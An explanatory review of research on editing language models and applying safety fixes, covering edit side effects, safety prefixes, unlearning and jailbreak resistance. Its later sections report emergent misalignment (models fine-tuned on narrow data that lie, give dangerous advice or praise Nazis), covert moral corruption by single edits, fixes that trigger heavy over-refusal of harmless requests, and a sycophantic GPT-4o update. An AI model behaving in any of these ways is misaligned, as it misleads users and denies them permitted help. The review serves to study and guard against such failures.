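Locality tests usually draw on a fixed set of unrelated questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, looked instead at facts that share people, places or things with the edited one. They built a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, a public database. Two facts are neighbours if they have an entity in common, so an edit to the capital of France is one step from other facts about France or Paris. In four models with 2 to 31 billion weights, they used LoRA to replace a true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for Paris. They then retested facts up to five steps away. If the model had answered $C_d$ facts correctly at distance $d$, and $F_d$ of these became wrong, the flip rate was

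$$FR_d = \frac{F_d}{C_d}$$

A fact that went from right to wrong is a negative flip, the closest equivalent of a regression in ordinary software. Across the four models, 36% of the facts flipped this way, ranging from 21% in the largest model to 52% in one with 9 billion weights.

Popular facts, meaning those that shared an answer such as "the United States" with many other facts, flipped more often than rare ones. Editing a popular fact also generally caused more errors elsewhere, although this pattern was clear in only one of the models. Name similarity did not explain the results, since its correlation with flipping was only 0.05. These results count against assuming that well-known facts are safe because the model has seen them often.

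The rates probably overstate what a careful edit would do. Each update trained the model on 650 question-and-answer pairs, up to eight times, to change one fact. An answer also had to match an accepted name exactly, so a change in answering style could count as an error. In one set of tests on the 9-billion-weight model, 94% of facts one step away flipped, and 75% still flipped five steps away. This modest drop with distance looks more like general damage than an error passing from fact to fact.

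Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the update for changing the model's answers to a small set of popular questions. This lowered the average flip rate in those tests from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 74.7% using random questions and 71.6% using rare facts. Even so, a model that loses two-thirds of the nearby facts is unfit for release.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared one editing method with one unlearning method on 13 models, using between 1 and 10,000 training examples. Edits tended to spread too far, especially when they concerned broad concepts. Unlearning tended to leave behind related knowledge that it should have removed, but it did less harm than editing to the model's performance on other subjects.

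### Judging retrieved documents

Many deployed models look up documents before they answer, and these documents sometimes contradict what the models learned in training. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether edits affect how a model resolves such conflicts for facts that nobody edited. In the main experiment, Anand made 1,000 successive factual edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked it questions about other subjects, each with a passage that supported or contradicted its remembered answer. Some of the contradicting passages were genuine updates, while others were false or falsely presented as authoritative.

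For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the test compares the probability of the remembered answer, $y_{\text{mem}}$, with that of the alternative, $y_{\text{alt}}$:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

A large positive score means that the model strongly favours the alternative, and a large negative score means that it strongly favours the answer it memorised. Before editing, the scores varied widely from fact to fact. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of LoRA, their spread on false passages was 36% smaller. The model had become less able to distinguish when it should rely on the document from when it shouldn't.

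This matters most for a system that answers only when it is confident. Anand sorted the decisions by confidence and calculated the error rate $r(s)$ among the most confident share $s$. The average over all shares is the area under the risk–coverage curve:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(s)\,ds$$

A lower AURC is better. Shrinking every confidence score by the same factor would leave the ranking and the AURC unchanged, so a rise means that confidence has become a worse guide to correctness. For comparison, Anand added random changes to the weights, some matched in size to an edit and some much more severe. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

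| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random, same size as an edit | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Random, most severe | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

The LoRA edits did not change the model's exam accuracy, but they harmed its judgement more than random damage that severely lowered its exam accuracy. Among the most confident quarter of its decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. In a fuller test, where the model answered from three retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT.

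The usual tests missed this because none of them gives the model a document that conflicts with its memory. Reliability and generality test the edited facts. Locality and MMLU test other knowledge, but the model answers from the question alone. Measuring average trust in documents would also have been misleading, because the LoRA edits lowered it and MEMIT raised it, while both made the model worse at judging when to trust a document. Perplexity tripled after LoRA, which was a warning sign, but it rose only slightly after MEMIT, which caused similar harm.

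The main results come from 174 facts and one fairly small model. The retrieval test was deliberately harsh, since every question came with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document. Still, the effect appeared on a second model and a second set of facts, and random changes of the same size did not produce it.

Anand also found a cruder failure. After 1,000 edits with published settings, three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to random guessing on MMLU. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout and locality looked normal, but a single general benchmark would have exposed all three failures.

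### How damage builds up

The number of edits affects the damage in every kind of experiment, but the damage doesn't always grow at the same pace. In the code study, which applied up to 287 edits in a row, more than half of the total loss came within the first 10 to 20 edits. By the end, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or PMET produced no programs that ran.

The memorised-text study found nearly the reverse. Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B without restoring the weights between edits, and repeated this with the same edits in three different orders. With OVE-MA limited to five changes per passage, perplexity rose from 16.6 to 17.9 after 50 edits, but averaged 69.5 after 100. A developer who saw only the first 50 results would have had little reason to expect this increase. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.1 after 100 edits, but left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared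 with 3.7% for OVE-MA.

Mathematics explains part of the build-up. In methods such as MEMIT, the edited matrix $W$ converts a key $k$, an internal vector that represents the subject, into a value that leads to the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write edit number $t$ as

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + r_t k_t^{\top}\left(k_t k_t^{\top} + K_0 K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

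where $r_t$ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the present one, and $K_0$ holds the keys of the original knowledge to protect. Nothing in the brackets protects earlier edits. Each new edit can add as much change as the last, so the upper limit on the total grows in proportion to $t$.

AlphaEdit restricts edits to directions meant to leave existing knowledge undisturbed, and it also adds the keys of all earlier edits to the term in brackets. That term then grows roughly in proportion to $t$, and the formula uses its inverse, so edit number $t$ can add only about $1/t$ as much change as the first. The limit on total change therefore grows like $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/t$, which is roughly logarithmic. Going from 1,000 edits to 10,000 raises this limit by about a third, compared with tenfold for a method that ignores earlier edits.

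A developer can do better by starting from the original matrix $W_0$ and making all the edits together. Leaving out two adjustable multipliers, the total change is then

$$\Delta = \left(\sum_{i} r_i k_i^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{i} k_i k_i^{\top} + K_0 K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Both sums grow as edits are added, but one effectively divides the other, so the total stays below a fixed limit. In tests on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 successive edits, while applying all the edits in one batch still worked with 10,000. Liu and colleagues derive a way to add edits one at a time that gives the same weights as the batch, apart from rounding errors.

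These limits assume that no single edit requires an extremely large change, which may not hold in real models. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) tracked the norm (overall size) of an edited weight matrix in Llama-2 7B. Under MEMIT, the norm rose from 117 to 122 over the first 100 edits, then to 6,307 by the 500th. This is much faster than proportional growth, perhaps because a damaged model needs ever larger corrections. Li and Chu attribute the model's decline partly to interference between overlapping updates.

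The direction of the changes matters as well as their size. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the few directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and the model's abilities collapsed at about the same pace. Protecting these directions preserved much of the model's general performance in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

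### Whether the order of edits matters

The same edits can leave a model usable or broken, depending on their order. In the three runs by Hakimi and colleagues, 100 OVE-MA edits raised perplexity by 1.5, 49.5 and 107.7. With 20 changes allowed per passage, the rises ranged from 8.1 to 747.4. REVS varied much less, with rises between 1.2 and 2.6. Anand found that reordering the edits barely changed the harm to Qwen's judgement of documents, but on Mistral-7B the rise in AURC varied from 0.047 to 0.149.

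An edit's position in a series also affects whether it lasts. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the first and last quarters of a long series of edits to a model that handles images and text. With methods that changed the weights, the recent edits scored considerably higher than the early ones. A developer who makes an important correction early should therefore retest it after every later edit.

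Editing in one batch largely removes the problem, since the sums in the formula for $\Delta$ don't depend on the order of the edits. For successive edits, a developer can try several orders and keep the best result. But that result will look better than a typical one, so the developer needs fresh test questions to judge it fairly.

### What later methods improved

Newer methods can make far more factual edits than the few dozen that Li and colleagues considered safe in 2024. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 successive edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B and preserved knowledge, mathematics and coding better than older methods. One of those, AlphaEdit, performed comparably at first but declined noticeably later. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language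 Models* (2026) also largely preserved general abilities, which declined under traditional methods.

The largest claim comes from a local form of fine-tuning, a relatively simple technique. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports nearly perfect edit success and preserved general abilities after using it to make 100,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two specialised methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits in the same test. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes both as stable in most runs of up to 20,000 edits, and extends its own tests to 500,000. Its scores for those longer runs cover the edited facts and their neighbours, so they don't show whether general abilities survived.

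*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually declined, though at different points. It also tested edits that described whole events instead of single facts, and one such edit with ROME cut the model's locality score from 56.7 to 23.4.

Keeping corrections outside the weights has its own drawback, because they may not carry over to reworded questions. In *MEMOIR* (2025), GRACE had perfect locality after 15,000 edits and recalled 99% of the edited answers, but it applied only 28% of them to reworded questions. The paper's new method applied 78%, with 98% locality. AlphaEdit scored 2% or less on every measure.

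The evidence that edits can be nearly harmless is therefore much stronger than it was in 2024, at least for short facts. But it is mostly scores on benchmarks that each method's inventors chose, and Anand's results show that such scores can stay level while something else gets worse. The evidence for code and memorised text covers far fewer edits.

### When retraining becomes the better choice

A developer who still has the original weights and a list of past edits can reapply all the corrections in one batch, which is an option between making one more edit and retraining. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest doing this well before a model shows signs of decline. Because the batch produces a new model, earlier test results no longer apply.

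If the batch also damages general abilities, or if the edits fail, more editing is unlikely to help. For example, most methods damaged the code models without teaching them the new function. Retraining on corrected data also makes more sense when the developer wants to change a broad skill rather than a list of separate answers.

No particular number of edits marks the turning point, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose a developer makes one edit a month, each edit costs $a$ per month in lost quality for as long as it remains, and retraining costs $R$ and removes all the damage. If the developer retrains every $N$ months, the average monthly cost is

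$$\frac{R}{N} + \frac{a(N+1)}{2}$$

which is lowest when $N = \sqrt{2R/a}$. If retraining costs as much as one edit's damage over 200 months, the developer should retrain after about 20 edits. Making retraining four times as expensive only doubles this to 40. The formula assumes that damage accumulates evenly, and the jump in perplexity between 50 and 100 edits in OLMo-7B shows that it may not. The answer is better treated as an upper limit, with an earlier retraining if test results start to fall.

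## Choosing the form of a safety fix and knowing how each form fails

A developer who finds a safety flaw in a released model can change the weights, add something to the start of every conversation, or check replies before users see them. No form of fix did best on every measure in published tests. Several methods that blocked most attacks also caused many harmless requests to be refused. A written instruction is the easiest fix to withdraw, but it often had little effect. For the drug-dose flaw, a written instruction is a good first step, and a small fine-tuning update is probably the best choice if the instruction isn't enough.

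### Six forms of fix

One form of safety fix is merging. The developer trains a copy of the model on safety data, subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights to find what the training changed, and adds some or all of that change to the released model. The table compares merging with the other forms.

| Form | How it works | Cost | Withdrawal | Main weakness in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
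| Targeted weight edit | Changes a few matrices to alter a specific answer | Little computing | Restore the old weights | May hide the old answer without erasing it |
| Safety fine-tuning | Trains the weights, or a low-rank update, on good replies | Hours to a day for a small model, plus the examples | Restore the old weights or detach the update | Later training can undo it |
| Unlearning | Trains the model away from harmful replies | Similar to fine-tuning | Restore the old weights | Disguised requests still succeed, and harmless ones fail |
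| Merging | Adds changes from a separately trained copy | Training the copy | Restore the old weights | Updates interfere with each other |
| Learned prefix | Puts trained numbers before every message | Under two hours for a small model | Stop adding the prefix | Later prefixes undo earlier ones |
| Prompt or filter | Gives a written instruction, or blocks bad replies | Minutes to write a prompt; a filter has to check every reply | Delete the prompt or switch off the filter | Small models often ignore the prompt |

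Restoring the old weights takes longer when customers have their own copies of the model. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, estimate that a model with 7 billion weights takes about 19 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection, compared with less than a second for a learned prefix.

### Safety policy patching

The learned prefix is the form most like a software patch. In the scheme Arif and colleagues call safety policy patching, a vendor sends customers a small file between major releases, and they attach it to the model they already have.

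A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it. The file contains 50 such lists, which go in front of the user's message. For Llama-2-7B, they total about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

To train the prefix, the vendor needs replies from a safer reference model, which can belong to a different family. In the first stage, training adjusts the prefix until the released model tends to reproduce the reference model's replies. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt $x$: a safe one, $y_w$, from the reference model and an unsafe one, $y_l$, from the released model. It adjusts the prefix to increase

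$$r = \log\frac{\pi_{+}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{+}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of a reply without the prefix and $\pi_+$ is the probability with it. If the prefix doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the unsafe one, $r$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. For toxicity, Arif and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different toxicity scores and a safe reply that scored no more than 0.5 out of 1.

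Neither stage was enough alone. The first produced fluent text that was almost as toxic as before, while the second reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

They tested the prefix on three flaws. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The bias score is the share of sentences containing a gendered word such as "he" or "she". The refusal score is the share of 320 harmful requests that got an unsafe reply. For comparison, they tried a short written instruction such as "Generate safe responses."

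| Flaw and model | No fix | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxicity, Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gendered words, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Gendered words, Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe replies, Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
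| Unsafe replies, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe replies, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The prefix also stopped three kinds of jailbreak (attempts to trick a model into a harmful reply) that had succeeded every time without it. But Arif and colleagues had first trained the models in the refusal tests to be compliant. The results show that a prefix can restore missing refusals, but they are weaker evidence of its effect on a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

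The size of the toxicity improvement is also uncertain. For Llama-2-7B with the prefix, one table gives a toxic rate of 12.5%, another 18.3% and a third 43%. The 18.3% comes from only five continuations per prompt, which should have produced a lower rate than 25 continuations did.

The prefix made the text somewhat less fluent. On the toxicity prompts, perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9 for Llama-2 and from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama-3. In the refusal tests it rose from about 2 to about 9, but the reference model's refusals had the same perplexity, so much of this rise probably reflects the difference between a refusal and an answer. General knowledge was tested only with the toxicity prefix, and it barely changed on the Llama models. Llama-2's MMLU score went from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3's from 66.0% to 65.9%, while Aya-23's fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

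A fix can score well on the bias test and still introduce a new fault. One prompt began with a friend who liked the colour gray, and another with a friend who liked collecting. With the prefix, Vicuna-7B continued both with nearly the same sentences about a friend who "is very social and outgoing", and mentioned neither gray nor collecting. The replies scored perfectly because they contained no gendered words.

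Arif and colleagues also trained low-rank updates on the same toxicity data. A rank-16 update reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but had about 200 times as many trainable parameters. It also slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix, probably because the update was kept separate from the weights.

### Fixes that leave the flaw reachable

Further training can bring back the behaviour that an incomplete fix was meant to remove. Arif and colleagues trained a prefix to reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B, then trained it again to reduce gender bias. The toxic rate rose from 43% to 58%, even though they mixed toxicity examples into the new training. When they then trained it for refusals, the rate reached 85%. Freezing the first prefix and appending new ones led to a higher rate, 93%. Averaging three separately trained prefixes led to a toxic rate of 99%, and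 the model gave safe replies to only 8% of harmful requests, about the same as with no prefix.

Each new safety fix caused a regression in an earlier one. A vendor therefore can't treat prefixes as independent patches that customers add and remove as they like. Even removing an old prefix requires new tests if a later one was trained to work alongside it.

Customers who train a patched model on their own data can also weaken its safety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes after only a small amount of harmless training data.

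Targeted edits can leave the old answer inside the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT work largely by disrupting attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. Blocking one shared set of weights recovered the original answers for over 80% of the edits used to find that set and 70% of other edits. Developers therefore can't rely on these methods to remove information completely, even though an ordinary user can't block weights.

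Disguised requests can bring back behaviour that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to unlearn harmful replies to a set of requests, then hid the same requests inside jailbreaks not used in training. These attacks succeeded 24% of the time before unlearning and 12% after gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the harmful replies less probable. After NPO, another unlearning method, they succeeded 30% of the time.

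### Over-refusal and SafePatching

A fix overreaches if the model starts refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Zhao and colleagues measured this over-refusal with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, and measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10. Two of the methods they compared, SafeDecoding and ROSE, adjust word probabilities while the model generates text.

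| Method | Successful attacks | Refusals of safe prompts | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.0% | 8.0% | 6.01 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 12.3% | 35.2% | 4.01 |
| Unlearning by NPO | 30.0% | 18.8% | 5.62 |
| SafeDecoding | 2.0% | 80.8% | 5.72 |
| ROSE | 1.0% | 43.2% | 4.14 |
| SafePatching | 7.3% | 3.3% | 6.14 |

After NPO, more attacks succeeded and the model refused more safe prompts. In a separate test with three rounds of unlearning, NPO eliminated harmful replies, but the model refused 99.5% of safe prompts. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have judged NPO a complete success. The refusal tests of the learned prefix have the same weakness, because a prefix that made the model refuse everything would also have scored 0%.

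SafePatching, Zhao and colleagues' own method, was an early attempt to reduce harmful replies and over-refusal together. They trained one copy of the model away from harmful replies and a second copy towards them, so that the second lost its refusals. They then calculated how each copy differed from the original weights $\theta$, discarded most of each change, and merged what was left:

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha P_S + \beta P_O}{p}$$

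Here $P_S$ comes from the safer copy, $P_O$ comes from the copy that no longer refuses, and $p$ is the share of each change that the method keeps. Dividing by $p$ makes up for the discarded part, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between safety and fewer refusals. The method limits conflicts by prioritizing weights that matter a lot for safety but not for over-refusal.

Both the balance and the choice of weights mattered. Adding only $P_O$ removed every refusal of safe prompts but let 81% of attacks succeed. Averaging the two changes reduced successful attacks to 13.5% but raised refusals of safe prompts to 9.7%, slightly above the original rate.

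SafePatching is mainly of historical interest now, as the largest model in its 2024 tests had 8 billion weights. Half of its update comes from training a model to give harmful replies. A year later, researchers found that this kind of training can affect behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples, a risk the 2024 tests did not cover.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws. The users in the examples had not asked for flawed code, and the replies did not mention the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples is called emergent misalignment.

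The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and colleagues also ran two control experiments. In one, the replies contained secure code. In the other, they contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither appeared to cause broad misalignment. The apparent intention behind the replies therefore seemed to matter, since the insecure code alone was not enough to explain the effect.

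One explanation is that the training strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity shared by four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing this pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without any fine-tuning raised them to as much as 45.4%. Removing the pattern from the weight updates had almost no effect, so restricting the directions in which weights can change may not be enough to prevent the problem.

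### Later experiments on emergent misalignment

Further training on good examples can make the problem seem to disappear. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

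Training on insecure code first and on 10,000 good conversations afterwards was much more effective. It left a rate of 0.41% with the coding instruction, although that was still about ten times the rate without that instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

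Training data can make a model misaligned without looking harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to ordinary questions, including arithmetic problems. Training on slightly wrong arithmetic led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the most absurd arithmetic raised that to over 60%. The model's general abilities changed little.

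They then changed single facts about current events, which is closer to what a developer does when correcting a model. For each of 12 facts, they wrote two sets of training replies asserting the same false outcome. To produce the first set, they told a model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. The second set described a consistent world in which the outcome was true. Training on the first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the first set, misalignment correlated closely with how strongly the model's internal activity still favoured the true version (0.96 on one set of questions).

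All of these models stated the new fact, so a reliability test would not have distinguished the safer ones. Inspecting the data would also have helped little, because a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether a model treats a new fact as true, as well as whether it repeats it. They suspect that a true correction carries the same risk if it contradicts what the model learned earlier, but they tested only false corrections.

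Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Controlling for the length of the replies also removed most of the rapid recovery that earlier work had attributed to a little good training.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task in another subject than to a different kind of task in a similar subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers afterwards.

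A single misalignment rate is also hard to interpret, because models with nearly the same overall rate can differ greatly in which behaviours became worse. Domingues and colleagues found this across eight models and 13 training datasets, using a benchmark of 3,202 test items that covers eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice. They leave out items on the same subject as the training data and report refusals and general ability separately.

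### How far this applies to safety edits

A typical safety edit trains a model on good replies, which makes emergent misalignment less likely. When Domingues and colleagues used the same prompts with good replies instead of bad ones, they found almost no broad shift towards misalignment. The risk is higher if the data accidentally includes bad examples or if the edit teaches the model to contradict what it has learned.

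Edits meant to reduce over-refusal are also risky. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained two models with about 7 billion weights each to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. This training could also weaken refusals in unrelated areas, but adding a small set of examples from those areas to the training largely restored the refusals.

A study of edits to ethical behaviour seems more reassuring at first. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, used ROME and a form of fine-tuning to change how models act in moral scenarios. For instance, an edit could make a model share credit for a group project instead of exaggerating its own part. The average changes in Llama-3-8B's general abilities were small:

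| Edit | Yes-or-no questions | Factual questions | School mathematics | Textual inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 33.0% | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| ROME, towards good behaviour | 61.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 84.5% |
| ROME, towards bad behaviour | 61.8% | 33.5% | 99.6% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuning, towards good behaviour | 61.4% | 32.7% | 99.6% | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuning, towards bad behaviour | 61.2% | 33.2% | 99.6% | 85.1% |

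But the same study found that a single edit could shift a model's moral judgements across many other scenarios, for better or worse. Huang and colleagues point out that someone could use this to corrupt a model without users noticing. Their results agree with the work on emergent misalignment, where general abilities also often survived. A stable exam score is good evidence that an edit has not damaged knowledge or reasoning, but very weak evidence that the model's conduct is unchanged.

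Even a shift towards apparently better conduct needs checking. In one of the study's scenarios, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can't speak, and the study counts refusal as the good action. Many people would disagree, so a higher moral score could partly mean that the model has shifted towards one side of a contested question.

### The form that suits the drug-dose case

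A targeted factual edit is a poor match for the drug-dose flaw because there is no single wrong fact to replace. Unlearning could remove knowledge the model needs for adult doses and emergencies. The rise in over-refusal after gradient ascent is a particular concern here because a parent may need urgent help. Merging is of little use when there is only one update.

The developer should start with a written instruction not to state doses for children, which it can write and withdraw within minutes. Such instructions did badly in Arif and colleagues' tests, but those tests used small models and very vaguely worded instructions. Huang and colleagues found that proprietary models followed instructions to behave well much more often than instructions to behave badly. If a specific instruction passes the tests a weight edit would have to pass, there is little reason to edit the weights. A filter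 could be a backup, but it would need to read the whole conversation, since a reply giving a dose in millilitres may not mention the patient's age.

If the model stops following the instruction in long conversations or doesn't follow it in some languages, low-rank fine-tuning is probably the best next step. The training examples can cover both sides of the boundary, including the adult and emergency questions that the model should still answer. During testing, the developer can keep the update separate from the weights, which slows the model but makes the update easy to withdraw. A learned prefix is a reasonable alternative, especially if customers have their own copies of the model, but the published tests used single prompts, so they don't show whether its effect would last through a long conversation.

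The replies in the training data should also be true. The model can say that a child's dose depends on weight and the strength of the syrup, but it should not claim to know nothing about children's doses. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to assert something it still treats as false is risky, although they did not test training a model to withhold information. To check for a broader shift, the developer should ask the model questions unrelated to medicine. Dubiński and colleagues' findings are a good reason to phrase some of these like the training examples, for instance as messages from a worried parent.

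## What the software record implies for safety edits

There is no known published rate of bad safety edits in production, so any estimate has to rely on analogy. The software record is a good enough guide to justify planning on at least one in five edits being bad before testing. If tests catch bad edits about as well as they catch bad software patches, a developer who ships ten edits will probably ship at least one bad one.

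OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) comes closest to a count of failed updates in production. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and withdrew one, which had made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. One failure in five is statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. These updates also involved broad new training, so they are a poor guide to targeted edits.

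### The argument from software fixes

The argument that safety edits should go wrong at least as often as software fixes has four premises:

1. A substantial share of software fixes are bad, including fixes that vendors have already released.
2. Unfamiliar code, hidden dependencies and haste cause many of these bad fixes.
3. The same causes are at least as strong when a developer edits a model's weights.
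4. Weight edits have no advantage large enough to make up for this.

There is good evidence that bad fixes are common in software. Most estimates put them at about 4% to 25% of fixes, and other kinds of changes fail at similar rates. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of all code changes in Firefox introduced a new bug, and calls this figure conservative because some bugs go undetected.

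The evidence about causes is weaker. Yin and colleagues link bad fixes to unfamiliar code, and *Incorrect bug fixes* links them to deadlines, but it is unclear how far the rate of bad fixes would fall if developers knew the code and had more time. Experienced developers introduce many bugs too, partly because they take on the most complex changes.

### Whether the same causes affect weight edits

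A reviewer can often find what is wrong with a software patch by reading it, but nobody can do this with a matrix in which millions of numbers have shifted slightly. This raises the estimate of how often safety edits cause regressions, but perhaps by less than it seems. An algorithm searches for weights that produce the wanted replies, and the developer judges the result by testing it, so the process doesn't rely on the developer understanding the old weights.

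The closest software equivalent of a safety edit is a patch that an AI agent writes and that people accept because it passes the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 11,041 such patches from 30 leading coding agents. All had passed the tests of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, but stricter tests rejected 19.8% as wrong. In one task, a program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

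*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives a lower estimate: 11.0% of the patches that had passed the tests were wrong. Running all of the developers' tests would still have missed half of the patches confirmed as wrong. Both estimates are within the range for human fixes, although coding agents have the advantage that they can read the code they change.

The case for hidden dependencies is stronger because researchers have observed them in edited models. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes edits meant to stop five models from lying or writing sexist replies when told to. For lying, the researchers gave each model pairs of prompts, one asking for a true answer to a question and the other for a false answer to the same question. They looked for large weights whose inputs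 were much more active when the prompt asked for a falsehood, and weakened, removed or reversed the top 4% in each matrix. They made a separate edit for sexism in the same way.

The sexism edits reduced sexist replies from 57.9% to 24.3% on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit also made the model more honest when ordered to lie, although none of the examples used for the edit involved lying. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues concluded that the edit had removed some "shared machinery" for following such orders.

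That side effect was welcome, but others were not. On four models, the edits against lying reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as fiction, by 8 to 29 percentage points. When the models did not comply, they mostly corrected the facts instead of refusing. In a separate test of multi-turn conversations, two of four edited models gave honest answers less often than before the edit. Falcon3-3B's rate fell from 58.4% to 51.3%.

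*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* also found that damage tended to spread more between subjects whose internal representations overlapped more. A developer can't see this overlap in the weights.

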